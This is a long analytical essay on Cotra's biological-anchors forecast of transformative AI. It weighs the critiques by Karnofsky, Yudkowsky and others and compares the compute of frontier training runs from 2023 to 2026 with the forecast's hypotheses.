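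These comparisons show that designed training can produce some abilities with far less computation than evolution used. They are less informative about the total, because a single difficult ability can determine it. Suppose that evolution used a tenth of its computation, 1e40 FLOP, on an ability that designed search finds a hundred times less efficiently. Training then takes at least 1e42 FLOP, ten times evolution's total, however little the other abilities need. AlphaStar learned only one game, with a clear score and a fast simulator. GPT-4 is better evidence because its abilities are much broader, but it learned from text that people had written, a product of human intelligence that evolution did not have.

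A commenter on Erdil's post argued that the evolution anchor predicts the success of deep learning so poorly that forecasters should discard it. Erdil replied that the figure is an upper bound and was never meant as a central estimate. He is right that successes using less compute don't refute an upper bound, but they also can't confirm that the bound holds for abilities nobody has yet trained.

### The bound that remains

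The corrections and savings can be put on one scale. Let c, e and l be the number of OOMs that the estimate should rise to allow for missed computation, the environment and luck. Let s be the number of OOMs that designed search saves. Then 1e41 FLOP is enough only if

s ≥ c + e + l.

Suppose the count is two OOMs too low, the environment adds one, and luck adds three, which is about right for six hard steps. Designed search then has to save at least six OOMs for the bound to hold. The requirement is 1e42 FLOP if it saves five, which is above the bound, and 1e37 FLOP if it saves ten, which is well below it.

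Evolution therefore provides a probability that 1e41 FLOP would be enough, which depends mostly on s, the quantity with the least direct evidence. Cotra's weights put this probability at no more than 85%. That is reasonable given how wasteful natural selection seems to be, but the figure depends much more on her confidence in designed search than on the count of nematodes.

Raising the evolution anchor by six orders of magnitude would hardly change Cotra's dates, since 1e41 FLOP is already out of reach for most or all of the century. The change matters more to people who treated evolution as an independent reason to expect human-level AI by 2100. Sempere had found that argument persuasive, and he recommended a small shift of 0.1% to 10% towards later dates for most readers.

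## Do biological compute estimates bound AI timelines at all?

A biological quantity can serve as an upper bound, a lower bound or a central estimate for R, the 2020 compute requirement. R is probably at most 1e41 FLOP if evolution's compute is an upper bound, and probably at least 1e24 FLOP if the compute of a human childhood is a lower bound. If a figure is a central estimate, R is about as likely to be above it as below. Each of these claims needs its own evidence, and much of the dispute over Cotra's forecast arises because critics object to using biological figures as central estimates, while defenders respond by justifying them as upper bounds.

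Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, imagines a Victorian scientist predicting when ships will travel through space. The scientist uses the Moon as his benchmark because it already travels through space, and he takes it to be 350 kilometres across (about a tenth of the true figure). The longest ship of 1858 measures about 200 metres, and ship length doubles every 18 years, so he predicts that ships will be as big as the Moon in 2052. Real spacecraft are tiny, so that date is useless as a lower bound or a central estimate. It might still work as an upper bound, since a ship that long, stood on its end, would reach into space, and the crew could climb up it. But this works only if such a ship could stand, which can't be determined from its length.

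### The bounds Karnofsky draws

Karnofsky accepts most of the criticisms of the model, in which TAI comes from one enormous training run where a single AI system learns the hardest tasks by trial and error. He thinks TAI is unlikely to be developed this way. He expects narrow systems to become useful first and attract money, attention and data on how people work with AI. Developers would use these to build broader systems, through new designs as well as larger training runs, until some combination of systems automated enough of science and technology to count as TAI.

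He also accepts that compute is probably not the only obstacle. Developers must find a way to give a model a huge number of tries at the right task, which could be prohibitively hard. Cotra's model leaves out influences that people can already name and that will almost certainly matter, whereas a climate model estimates and combines every major influence on the temperature. He therefore doesn't think Cotra's model identifies the most likely year.

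Instead, he uses it to judge which probabilities someone could reasonably defend.

| TAI by | Karnofsky's own probability | Range he finds understandable |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | At least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | About two thirds | One third to 90% |

These ranges are wide, and they limit probabilities rather than dates. They mainly rule out the view that TAI can be dismissed altogether. That is enough for his purpose of deciding how seriously to take the possibility that this is the most important century in history.

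His case for 2060 is that by then developers could pay for about the largest training runs anyone could imagine needing, with models ten times the size of a brain. They would also have had forty years to deal with other obstacles, roughly the time since the Apple IIe came out. By 2100, he writes, they could afford as many computations as all the animals in history have performed, and would have worked on those obstacles for longer than programmable computers have existed.

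On Cotra's figures, both claims about compute are a little too strong. If the computation a dollar buys doubles every 2.5 years from 1e17 FLOP in 2020, a trillion dollars buys about 7e33 FLOP in 2060, but the long-horizon median is 1e34 FLOP even after all the algorithmic progress she allows. In 2100, a trillion dollars buys about 1e35 FLOP, but the evolution anchor requires 1e36. Compute would be plentiful for the medium-horizon hypothesis but marginal or insufficient for the more demanding ones. Karnofsky is more cautious in his probabilities than in his description of the compute. He would be mildly surprised if TAI hadn't arrived by 2060. On most subjects that would mean a probability of 60% to 65%, but he lowers it to 50% because he thinks the claim carries a burden of proof.

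A ceiling on required compute supports only the lower end of each range. If R is probably below some amount, and developers will be able to afford that amount by 2060, a very low probability for 2060 is hard to defend. But a ceiling can't show that TAI by 2036 is less than 50% likely, because R could be far below the ceiling. Karnofsky puts the probability below 50% because he thinks long-horizon training would be unaffordable by 2036 and fifteen years may be too short to assemble data and environments, and because he sees no particular reason to expect a new paradigm so soon. In his later reply to Yudkowsky, he says the model offers no argument for changing the minds of people who expect TAI early for reasons unrelated to biology.

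His 50% for 2060 also makes that year his median estimate. He reaches it partly through informal reasoning about what the model omits, but he still uses the model to help set a central estimate as well as a bound.

### Yudkowsky's case against any biological figure

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that the whole calculation should have no influence on anyone's expectations. His subject is artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with the broad abilities of a person. He thinks its date depends on the available hardware, on how much researchers know about building minds, and on how much computation AGI requires at each level of knowledge. If C(t) is the compute available in year t and K(t) is the state of knowledge, AGI becomes possible when

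C(t) ≥ R(K(t)).

Forecasters can extrapolate C, but they have no graph of K, and nobody knows how R depends on K. A biological figure gives the resources that a very different process needed. Yudkowsky thinks it doesn't reveal R for any level of human knowledge.

Yudkowsky compares computation with energy. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody concludes that AGI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because brains and chips plainly use energy in different ways. He thinks they use computation just as differently, and that comparing the amounts of computation seems reasonable only because we know so little about how either uses it.

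In a reply quoted by Astral Codex Ten, Karnofsky says he would take a forecast based on power consumption seriously if AI performance improved systematically as machines used more power for computation, if machines had shown insect-like abilities at about the power an insect uses and were coming within a few orders of magnitude of the power the brain uses, and if no better measure were available. He thinks computation is a better measure.

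This is a good reply to the charge that the choice of computation is arbitrary. It does less to establish how a brain's FLOP compare with a network's, because scaling laws relate networks' compute to their performance, and the link to brains depends on rough comparisons such as Cotra's with mice and bees.

Yudkowsky is confident about one comparison himself. He thinks a mind as capable as a person's could run on fewer operations per second than a brain usefully performs. A typical neuron fires at most about 200 times per second, so the brain has to do an enormous amount in parallel. A fast sequential machine can imitate a slow parallel one, but the reverse isn't generally true. Neurons are also noisy, and a precise machine can imitate a noisy one more easily than the other way round. If he is right, the brain's speed is no floor on the compute needed to run AGI, but it could be a generous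 ceiling. (He adds that the brain uses about half a million times more energy than thermodynamics requires, but this concerns the energy per operation rather than the number of operations that thinking takes.)

### Moravec's forecast for 2010

Yudkowsky's main historical example is Hans Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children*. Moravec used the retina, whose computations researchers understood unusually well, to estimate that the whole brain performs 1e13 operations per second. He projected that supercomputers would reach that speed by about 2010 and, according to Yudkowsky, expected human-level AI at around the same time. Yudkowsky says supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but human-level AI did not arrive then.

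A mistake about the brain can't account for much of the error. Cotra's central estimate of 1e15 FLOP/s is a hundred times higher, but at the pace Yudkowsky describes, hardware improves a hundredfold in only about seven years.

Cotra's distinction between running a mind and training one explains the failure better, because Moravec estimated only the compute needed to run one. Her median estimate for medium-horizon training is 3e34 FLOP, which would take a machine performing 1e13 operations per second about 100 trillion years.

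Yudkowsky replies that this correction depends on hindsight. In 1988, people wrote a chess program and then ran it, and they could train neural networks only a few layers deep. Even in 2007, the winning entry for the Netflix Prize, a machine learning contest, combined 107 models from several families. A modern researcher would ask why the team didn't train one large model, but nobody then had a standard way to get better results by using far more compute. The compute needed for a huge training run became the natural quantity to estimate only once deep learning had taken over, and Yudkowsky thinks a later paradigm could make it irrelevant.

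Paul Christiano disputed this account of Moravec in the comments on *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. He found a passage where Moravec says that if hardware kept improving at the same rate, a $10 million supercomputer would be fast enough before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030. Christiano took the surrounding text to predict transformative effects between those dates, with broad error bars. Another comment cites the book's section "Human equivalence in 40 years", which points to 2028. If Moravec's forecast was for 2028, it hasn't failed yet.

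On Yudkowsky's reading, Moravec's failed forecast undermines one kind of upper bound, because having enough hardware to run a mind clearly doesn't guarantee that someone will find the program. The failure doesn't directly undermine a bound based on evolution's total compute, which includes the search for the design, although that estimate has its own doubtful premises about luck and environments. Moravec's failure also fits awkwardly with Yudkowsky's expectation that Cotra's date is too late, since Moravec's mistake, as Astral Codex Ten points out, was to expect AI too soon.

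Yudkowsky also points to Platt's law, a generalisation that every forecast puts strong AI thirty years after the date of writing. Cotra's median of about 2050, published in 2020, fits almost perfectly. Moravec's forecast of 2010 and Ray Kurzweil's 2001 forecast of 2023 were each 22 years away when made. Matthew Barnett tested the law on a collection of past forecasts. According to Astral Codex Ten, his regression line didn't match the law well, and implied that a forecast made in 2020 should put AI more than thirty years away. When he removed all forecasts later than 2100, the fit improved and the median distance was 25 years.

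The pattern gives some reason to suspect that forecasters adjust a central date until it sounds sensible, but it is not evidence about whether 1e41 FLOP would be enough. Karnofsky also replied that predicting TAI a few decades out may simply have been a good forecast. If TAI arrives around 2060, as he expected, or earlier, as Yudkowsky expected, someone who predicted in 1988 that it would come between 2010 and 2020 was much closer than most people then.

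### Which claims survive new methods

Researchers rarely lose a method once they have it, so the compute requirement can only fall as knowledge grows. If 1e41 FLOP would have been enough in 2020, it will still be enough in 2040. An upper bound on the requirement therefore stays valid as new methods appear, but a lower bound can become wrong, and the central estimate falls over time.

Yudkowsky argues that developers look for the cheapest and earliest route to AGI, and won't train a brain-sized network through ten trillion updates just because a forecaster can estimate the cost. If AGI arrives in 2040, he expects it to come by a route that nobody at Open Philanthropy knew how to take. If it arrives in 2025, researchers may already know the route, but then the forecast must be wrong somewhere else. This is a persuasive argument against treating Cotra's training runs as a picture of the first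 AGI, and Karnofsky agrees with it. It is less fair to her probability distribution, which gave some weight to early dates as well as late ones.

Yudkowsky needs a different argument against the upper bound. When the Open Philanthropy character in his dialogue suggests that the calculation is at least a soft upper bound, he answers that it assumes the architecture would work at all. He suspected that a network with exactly GPT's design, scaled up to the size of a brain, would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3, at about the level he expected of GPT-4. Karnofsky replied that the exact design might fail but that something fairly close to it was a strong contender. Developers have since gone well beyond GPT-4, but partly by adding reinforcement learning on long reasoning, so their success doesn't show how far the unmodified design would have improved.

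The character then points out that if the methods would work, the estimate is a ceiling and AGI may well come sooner, but if they might not work, it is hard to be sure that the estimate is too high. Yudkowsky grants that this objection is somewhat fair. He thinks biological estimates reveal very little about the date, and he separately thinks, from his own model, that Open Philanthropy's dates are too late. His expectation of early AGI therefore doesn't follow from his criticism of the anchors, and someone could accept the criticism and still expect AGI in 2080.

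| Argument | Effect on a ceiling | Effect on a floor | Effect on a centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brains and machines use computation differently | Weakens it if machines might be much less efficient | Weakens it if machines might be much more efficient | Removes most of its support |
| Later methods will need less compute | None | Undermines it | Makes it too high |
| Existing methods may stop improving at any scale | Undermines it | None | Makes it too low |
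| Moravec's hardware arrived and AI did not | Undermines it if it covers only running a mind | None | Makes it too low |
| Forecasts are always about thirty years out | None | None | Suggests that forecasters chose it to sound reasonable |

Several commenters on *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* defended compute as a guide to timelines even when methods change. Carl Shulman argued that computing power had grown by many orders of magnitude, while the human labour applied to AI had grown by only a few. He concluded that compute was the largest source of change, and said it also helped researchers find better algorithms. Vanessa Kosoy objected that a constant amount of labour still produces a growing stock of algorithms. She asked whether chatbots in the style of ELIZA, an early conversation program, could at any scale compete with GPT-3.

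Mark Xu answered that each algorithm makes good use of additional compute up to a certain range, beyond which returns diminish steeply. At small scales, old and new algorithms perform similarly. A new algorithm helps mainly because it keeps improving at scales where the old one has stopped. On this view, researchers find the next algorithm fairly soon after they have the compute to use it.

Kosoy pointed out that this could justify a biological ceiling but not the neural network hypotheses, which carry 65% of the weight in Cotra's forecast. If brains use the best algorithm that people could find, machines will match them at about the same compute, and if brains use a worse one, machines will match them sooner. But the neural network hypotheses assume the algorithms of 2020, which on Xu's account could reach their limits long before a network is as large as a brain. Compute might scale quite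 differently with network size for the algorithms that replace them.

This criticism is more precise than Yudkowsky's. It leaves some support for treating the evolution and lifetime anchors as ceilings, provided that designed learning is about as good as nature's. The part of the forecast that determines its median also assumes that a scaling law measured on much smaller networks continues to hold.

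### Do the model's own terms answer the objection?

Cotra's model arguably allows for new methods, because it includes a residual weight and a term for algorithmic progress, which represents the fall in R as knowledge grows. Yudkowsky gives two more examples to argue that the model's rate of algorithmic progress ignores paradigm changes. If that rate held across such changes, people should be able to match GPT-2 with pre-transformer techniques and about twice the compute, and to build a professional-level Go program with 2006 techniques and 8 to 16 times AlphaGo's compute.

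In chess, whether hardware or software looks more important depends on the target. Christiano compared Fritz, which won the 1995 world computer championship, with a modern program. Modern software would have let someone win that championship with about fifty times less compute, while modern hardware would have made the necessary compute far more than a thousand times cheaper, so hardware looks several times more important. If the target is the 2015 standard of play, however, software looks far more important, because the old programs basically can't reach it with any amount of compute. Nobody has yet reached TAI, so it resembles the 2015 standard more than the 1995 one.

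Yudkowsky also offers a rough measure, mainly to persuade people who insist on biological anchors. He suggests that, with the knowledge of 1960, the quickest way to get AGI from an unlimited computer might have been to evolve programs, which would have taken about 1e43 operations. By 2021, gradient descent had lowered the requirement by ten orders of magnitude, towards the computation of a single brain, and he expects it to fall further.

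His figures imply a rate close to Cotra's. A drop of ten orders of magnitude in 61 years means the requirement halves every 1.8 years, compared with every two years in her medium-horizon hypothesis. They differ mainly about how long this can continue. Thirty more years at his rate would reduce the requirement by a factor of about 80,000, whereas she caps the medium-horizon gain at 1,000. He also expects jumps that nobody can time, rather than the smooth curve she draws. Raising her caps would answer part of the objection without changing the framework, but it wouldn't help anyone predict the jumps.

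The residual weight covers the possibility that 2020 methods never work at any relevant scale. Yudkowsky calls it "probably false" that the architecture could produce human intelligence, so he would presumably set the residual well above Cotra's 10%. But a larger residual makes her forecast later, whereas he expects other methods to arrive first. With a 50% residual, her forecast gives only a 28% chance of affordable TAI by 2052.

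To represent his view, the forecast would need a separate term. Let F be the model's probability that TAI is affordable by a given year, and let N be the probability that some route outside the model has produced it by then. If F and N are independent, the total probability is

1 − (1 − F)(1 − N).

With Cotra's F of 50% for 2052 and an invented N of 30%, the total is 65%. Someone who trusts 2020 methods less might have an F of 28% but an N of 60%, for a total of 71%. That person doubts deep learning more than Cotra does but still expects TAI sooner. The existing terms can't produce this combination, so they leave the objection mostly unanswered. However, Yudkowsky gives no way to estimate N.

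Karnofsky doubted that N would be large by 2040. Deep learning had produced most of the breakthroughs in AI for nearly a decade, and neural networks had been a contender throughout the field's history. He suspected that paradigms had changed more often in the past because the field was making less progress then. This is a reasonable argument for expecting neural networks to last, but a much smaller change could also upset the forecast. Yudkowsky's example is a better way to train a large network in separate parts, which he would still count as deep learning.

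### How far the forecast should move anyone

On Astral Codex Ten in 2022, Alexander wrote that, besides the point about paradigm shifts, he was most persuaded by Yudkowsky's argument that biological anchors are the wrong tool altogether. He still thought the forecast deserved some weight, for two reasons. First, Christiano's comparison of natural and human designs suggests that nature's advantage is usually finite and often only a few orders of magnitude, so a forecaster can widen the error bars by that much to account for it. The comparison's estimates span five orders of magnitude, though, and some will change as technology improves. Second, Shulman argued that once enough compute is available, a paradigm to use it tends to appear.

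The size of his update was less impressive. He already relied on forecasts from the prediction site Metaculus, which pointed to the 2040s, and an expert survey, which pointed to the 2060s. Cotra's estimate of the 2050s was about the average of the two. He couldn't move towards Yudkowsky's view by a definite amount, because Yudkowsky had deliberately given no probabilities and said only that he seemed to expect AGI well before 2050.

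This agreement between sources only weakly supports the anchors. If several forecasts share a bias toward placing AI a few decades away, averaging them won't remove it.

Yudkowsky also argues against the idea that people who are unsure should move towards Open Philanthropy's dates by default. A character in his dialogue claims that a wider distribution is humbler, so any doubt about an early forecast should make it later. Yudkowsky asks him to consider a forecast with a median 50,000 years away. Its distribution is far wider, but it gives AGI only about a 1% chance of arriving within a thousand years, which the character admits would be overconfident. People who doubt their own forecast have reason to move towards a biological median only if that median has some independent support.

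### A bound or a best guess?

In her 2020 report, Cotra argues that by the time developers can afford the route she describes, somebody may already have found a cheaper one, which would make her probabilities underestimates. Some of her technical advisers were fairly confident that they were. But she also lists reasons why the probabilities might be too high, and concludes that they are most reasonably read as "a rough central estimate", neither particularly conservative nor aggressive. Karnofsky is right that she never assumed TAI would come from the methods of 2020, but she did offer a central date, as Yudkowsky says.

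The question came up again in late 2025 and early 2026, in an online exchange about Open Philanthropy's past beliefs about AI. Yudkowsky said that the organisation had promoted the estimate and been guided by it, and that this reflected worse on Open Philanthropy than on Cotra. He would probably not have objected if Open Philanthropy had labelled the work as obviously wrong but possibly useful for somebody to build on. He also thought his 2021 criticism had proved clearly correct and had made almost no difference to the organisation.

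Another participant thought this was weirdly harsh, because the forecast had never presented its assumptions with much confidence, and many people in the effective altruism movement had expected AI even later. For them, it mainly made a date beyond 2100 harder to defend. In this account, the forecast served as an upper bound on timelines and moved people in what now looks like the right direction.

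Daniel Kokotajlo agreed that his arguments for early dates built on Cotra's. Yudkowsky asked what use a method was if it could give Kokotajlo's 2030 or Cotra's 2050 equally well, and why its users didn't admit that the intuition came first. Kokotajlo answered that, as far as he could tell, working with the model had changed his intuitions. He accepted that people often fit models to their intuitions, but still found the model useful for expressing and refining them.

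Yudkowsky's question damages the central estimate, because if reasonable choices of input can move the median by twenty years, the median mostly reflects those choices. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* now considers Cotra's median implausibly late. This sensitivity to inputs matters less for an upper bound. If the model allows for TAI by 2030 on some reasonable inputs, and by 2060 on many others, then very low probabilities of TAI need a special argument.

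Open Philanthropy cared most about the chance of TAI within 10 to 20 years. A ceiling on compute could help show that such an early date was possible, but estimating the chance required judgements about how far below the ceiling R might be. A ceiling couldn't justify believing that TAI was probably thirty years away, so anyone who planned around that date was relying on the centre of the distribution.

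## Training compute since 2023 compared with the hypotheses

Large training runs can test the low end of the distribution over R. If developers train a model with a given amount of compute and TAI doesn't follow, R is probably higher than that amount. AlphaStar's run, the largest of 2019, used about 1e23 FLOP. The largest runs since 2023 have used 200 to 5,000 times as much.

### How large the runs were

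Few developers publish their training compute, so Epoch AI estimates it using one of three main methods. The simplest works when the developer discloses the size of the model and its training data. Training takes about six FLOP per parameter for each token (a word or word fragment). Meta trained Llama 3.1-405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so training took about 6 × 4.05e11 × 1.56e13, or 3.8e25 FLOP.

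If those numbers are secret, Epoch AI can estimate the compute by multiplying the number of chips by their speed, the length of the run and the share of peak speed they probably reached. When too little is known about the hardware, it infers the compute from benchmark scores. In tests on models with known compute, estimates from benchmark scores were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range from 1.1 to 5.

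| Model | Year | Training compute (FLOP) | Basis of the estimate | Epoch AI's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2.1e25 | Hardware and training time | Low precision |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 2023 | 5.0e25 | Hardware and benchmark scores | Low precision |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 2024 | 3.8e25 | Parameters and data | High precision |
| GPT-4.5 | 2025 | 6.4e25 | Apparently benchmark scores | Low precision |
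| Claude Opus 4 | 2025 | 1.5e26 | Comparison with related models | Speculative |
| Grok-3 | 2025 | 4.6e26 | Hardware, training time and xAI's statements | High precision |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | 5e26 | Scaled up from Grok-3 | Significant uncertainty |

The GPT-4.5 figure may be too low. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) uses $200 million as an illustrative cost for the main stage of GPT-4.5's training. Grok 4 cost about $490 million to train, or roughly a dollar per 1e18 FLOP. At that price, $200 million buys 2e26 FLOP, three times the figure in the table.

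The Grok 4 figure may be too high. Epoch AI estimates that the run took 246 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips, and warns that the estimate depends on statements from xAI that are often vague. An H100 can perform at most about 9.9e14 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision, so the chips could have performed at most 8.8e26 FLOP in that time. To reach a total of 5e26, they would have had to run at 57% of peak. Epoch AI's analysis of other developers' runs assumes only 15% to 35% for pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, and 5% to 20% for reinforcement learning. If xAI divided the hours equally between the two, those ranges give 9e25 to 2.4e26 FLOP. Arithmetic at 8-bit precision, which doubles the peak speed, would raise the top of the range to 4.8e26.

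An error of this size matters little for this comparison, because even a factor of five is only 0.7 orders of magnitude, and the medians of the six hypotheses span 13 or 14.

### The best models were not the largest

Each full generation of GPT had used about 100 times as much compute as the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed about 1e27 FLOP of pre-training to continue the pattern. GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI had found that reinforcement learning on a smaller model gave better returns, and it had little time, because of competition, to try the same methods on a larger one.

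Like GPT-5, most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than about 6e25 FLOP, three times GPT-4's compute. Grok 4's compute is therefore the right figure for judging which levels of compute have failed to produce TAI, but it is more than the leading abilities of 2025 required.

Epoch AI expected the growth in compute to resume with GPT-6, but public compute estimates are lacking for the closed frontier models of 2026. In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* gives some evidence about GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI's president called the company's first training run on more than 100,000 chips. A chip of that generation can perform about 2.5e15 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision. If the run lasted three to six months at 15% to 35% of peak speed,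 it used between 3e26 and 1.4e27 FLOP. The duration is a guess, so this range shows only that Astra's training run need not have been much larger than Grok 4's.

### Against the medians in physical FLOP

Grok 4's training compute of 5e26 FLOP is 500 times the raw lifetime figure of 1e24, which GPT-4 had already passed by a factor of about 20. Grok 4's compute is half of the 1e27 lifetime median that Cotra reached by allowing for machines' inefficiency, and a twentieth of the 1e28 she reached after excluding amounts of compute that companies could already afford. The short-horizon median of 1e31 is 20,000 times Grok 4's compute, or 4.3 OOMs higher, and the medium-horizon median is almost eight OOMs higher.

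Planned data centres should soon allow training runs that reach the middle of the lifetime distribution. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expects one Microsoft site to be capable of more than 225 GPT-4-scale runs a month by the end of 2027. That is about 4.7e27 FLOP a month, so a three-month run using the whole site would pass 1e28 FLOP.

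The short-horizon median is much further off. The compute of frontier language models has grown by about 5x a year since 2020, and at that rate the largest run would reach 1e31 FLOP in about 2031. That growth may slow, since Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown by only about 2.5x a year since 2024. If the largest run grew by 2.5x a year, it would reach 1e31 FLOP in about 2036.

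### Converting to 2020 terms

Cotra's medians assume 2020 algorithms, so the fairer comparison is in effective compute, with 2020 as the base year. If algorithms improve by a factor of g each year, a run of 5e26 FLOP in 2025 is worth

5e26 × g⁵

in 2020 terms. The table applies the rates discussed earlier. Epoch AI summarise Cotra's own halving time as two to three years, and the second row uses the middle of that range. The 3x rate is close to the estimate from language models up to 2023. The 6x rate is Epoch AI's central estimate from December 2025, and the first and last rows are the ends of its range.

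The last column gives the share of Cotra's 2020 probability at or below each level, using the same approximation as the illustrations of the 2022 weights. The approximation centres the lifetime anchor on 1e28 FLOP and the short-horizon hypothesis on 3e31 FLOP, which is probably its unrounded median.

| Yearly gain from algorithms | Gain over five years | Grok 4 in 2020 terms (FLOP) | Position | Share of Cotra's probability |
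|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1x | 5e26 | Just under the adjusted lifetime median | 1% |
| 1.3x (halving every 2.5 years) | 4x | 2e27 | Between the lifetime medians of 1e27 and 1e28 | 2% |
| 3x | 240x | 1.2e29 | One OOM above the lifetime anchor, about two below the short-horizon median | 6% |
| 6x | 7,800x | 4e30 | Above the GPT-N anchor and within one OOM of the short-horizon median | 13% |
| 50x | 310 million x | 1.6e35 | Past the medium-horizon median | 53% |

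Which hypothesis developers have reached depends on the assumed rate. At Cotra's rate, they are still testing the lifetime anchor. At 6x a year, they are well into the short-horizon range. At the top of Epoch AI's range, they have covered more than half of her distribution with a training run that cost less than $500 million.

Two of Cotra's other assumptions would lower the higher figures. She caps the total algorithmic gain at 100x for both the lifetime and short-horizon hypotheses, so under those hypotheses Grok 4 counts as at most 5e28 FLOP. If the few years of development in R already cover the general improvements of 2020 to 2023, only two years of gains remain, and the 3x rate gives 4.5e27 FLOP instead of 1.2e29.

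### Why a measured rate may not transfer

All these rates describe how quickly the compute needed for some particular task fell, and nobody has measured one for a transformative task. Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, compared Cotra's inputs with predictions from a 2022 forecasting tournament. For algorithmic progress, forecasters in the tournament predicted how efficiently networks would learn to classify photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection. This was a reasonable choice because Cotra had used the same kind of evidence, but progress in labelling photographs may have little to do with progress in automating research.

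Different measures of algorithmic progress can give different results even for the same models. In November 2026, OpenAI published figures for how well its models predict text after pre-training. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the figures differ little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although almost three years separate the two models. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later stages of training, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. A forecaster would have found hardly any algorithmic progress at OpenAI in those years by measuring text prediction, but a great deal by measuring coding or mathematics.

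Epoch AI finds that the price of using a model to reach a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level.

If TAI requires several abilities, the one that improves most slowly can determine the total compute needed. In a hypothetical case, half of R in 2020 was for language and half was for learning new skills quickly. If the compute for language falls by 6x a year and the compute for learning skills falls by 1.2x, after five years almost none of the language half remains, but 40% of the other half does. The total has fallen by a factor of five, though someone who had measured only language would have expected it to fall by a factor of 7,800.

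This is a reason to treat the 6x row as an upper estimate for a model that must learn as efficiently as a person. The reason is weaker under the lower bar Cotra set in 2022, which requires a model to automate most machine learning research, because coding is one of the tasks on which models have improved fastest.

### What the absence of TAI does to the weights

The world economy is not doubling every two and a half years, so these runs have not produced TAI as Cotra defined it in 2020. The harshest update assumes that any run with enough compute to produce TAI would already have done so. The probability that each hypothesis places below Grok 4's effective compute then falls to zero, and the remaining weights scale up to total 100%.

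| Hypotheses | 2020 weight | After Grok 4, at 1.3x a year | At 3x a year | At 6x a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime anchor | 5% | 3% | 2% | 1% |
| Short-horizon | 20% | 20% | 19% | 15% |
| Genome, medium-horizon and long-horizon | 55% | 56% | 58% | 61% |
| Evolution anchor and larger requirements | 20% | 20% | 21% | 23% |

(The columns may not add up to 100% because of rounding.)

The lifetime anchor loses much of its weight at every assumed rate of algorithmic progress. The other hypotheses change little because most of their probability lies far above any amount of compute developers have tried. Faster algorithmic progress also means that developers have already tested more of Cotra's distribution without producing TAI. A rate of 6x a year may lead someone to expect TAI soon, but it also implies that about an eighth of the distribution has been tested without success.

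The full update is too strong, for the same reason as Cotra's cutoff at AlphaStar's compute. Developers trained these models on text, code and problems with checkable answers, but they didn't try every task that might have led to a transformative model. If there was only an even chance that a sufficient run would have produced TAI by now, the weight on the lifetime anchor falls from 5% to a little over 3% at the 3x rate.

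Other evidence reduces the weight on the highest compute requirements. OpenAI's text-prediction figures began to improve again with GPT-5.3, whereas a sceptic might have expected larger runs to stop helping soon after GPT-4. thezvi considers the improvement between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2 very large, and an unreleased model did better still. However, OpenAI tested the models on a small amount of text, and the researcher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact.

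Broader tests also show continued improvement. Bogaart and colleagues report that Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174 on Epoch AI's index of general capability, above the trend for reasoning models before Astra. Continued improvement makes it less likely that gradient descent fails at every scale, so the residual weight should probably not rise as the last row of the table suggests. But it is weak evidence about runs ten orders of magnitude larger.

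### Coding models and the lower bar

Under the 2022 bar, the same models look more like evidence for the low estimates, because AI systems now do much of the coding in AI research. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic reported that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. In September, the company said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Both figures are self-reported, and the second relies on Anthropic's own models to rate the work.

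In an outside account, testers for the newsletter Latent Space had GPT-6 Astra build benchmarks, monitor its own experiments, stop and restart them, and fix problems. They compared this with the work of a junior AI engineer, who would cost between $200 and $1,000 a day, while Astra cost about $100 for two days.

The main counterevidence is the speed of research. Cotra imagined an AI developer that would make human researchers ten times faster, but Anthropic has found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress. This is compatible with the 80% figure. If writing code takes 30% of a project's time and a model does 80% of it instantly, the project takes 76% as long and research speeds up by only 1.3x. By this measure, no training run has met the lower bar, although the models can do a large part of the work it describes.

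Cotra estimates that a mouse's brain performs about 1e12 FLOP/s, based on its roughly 1e12 synapses. Llama 3.1-405B performs about two FLOP per parameter for each token, and people read about five tokens a second, so it performs about 4e12 FLOP per subjective second. Her tenfold allowance for less efficient architectures reduces this to 4e11, which is below her estimate for a mouse. Most of the best models of that period used a similar amount of training compute, and they could write working software. Either comparisons with animals are a poor guide to what a language model can do, or a network needs far less capacity for programming than a brain needs for everything it does.

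The coding models of 2024 and 2025 used not much more than 1e11 or 1e12 FLOP per subjective second, the model size at which Cotra thought the lifetime anchor hypothesis might prove correct, though she considered that unlikely.

Her formula for training compute also holds up well at this scale. With a horizon of one second and the value of K from her video game example, it gives 1.3e25 FLOP for a model the size of Llama 3.1-405B, about a third of what Meta used. So the open question is how large a model has to be, and how long its horizon, before it can automate research. Under the lower bar, R is in the lifetime anchor's range if a few times the size of Llama is enough, and in the short-horizon range or above if the model has to be as large as a brain.

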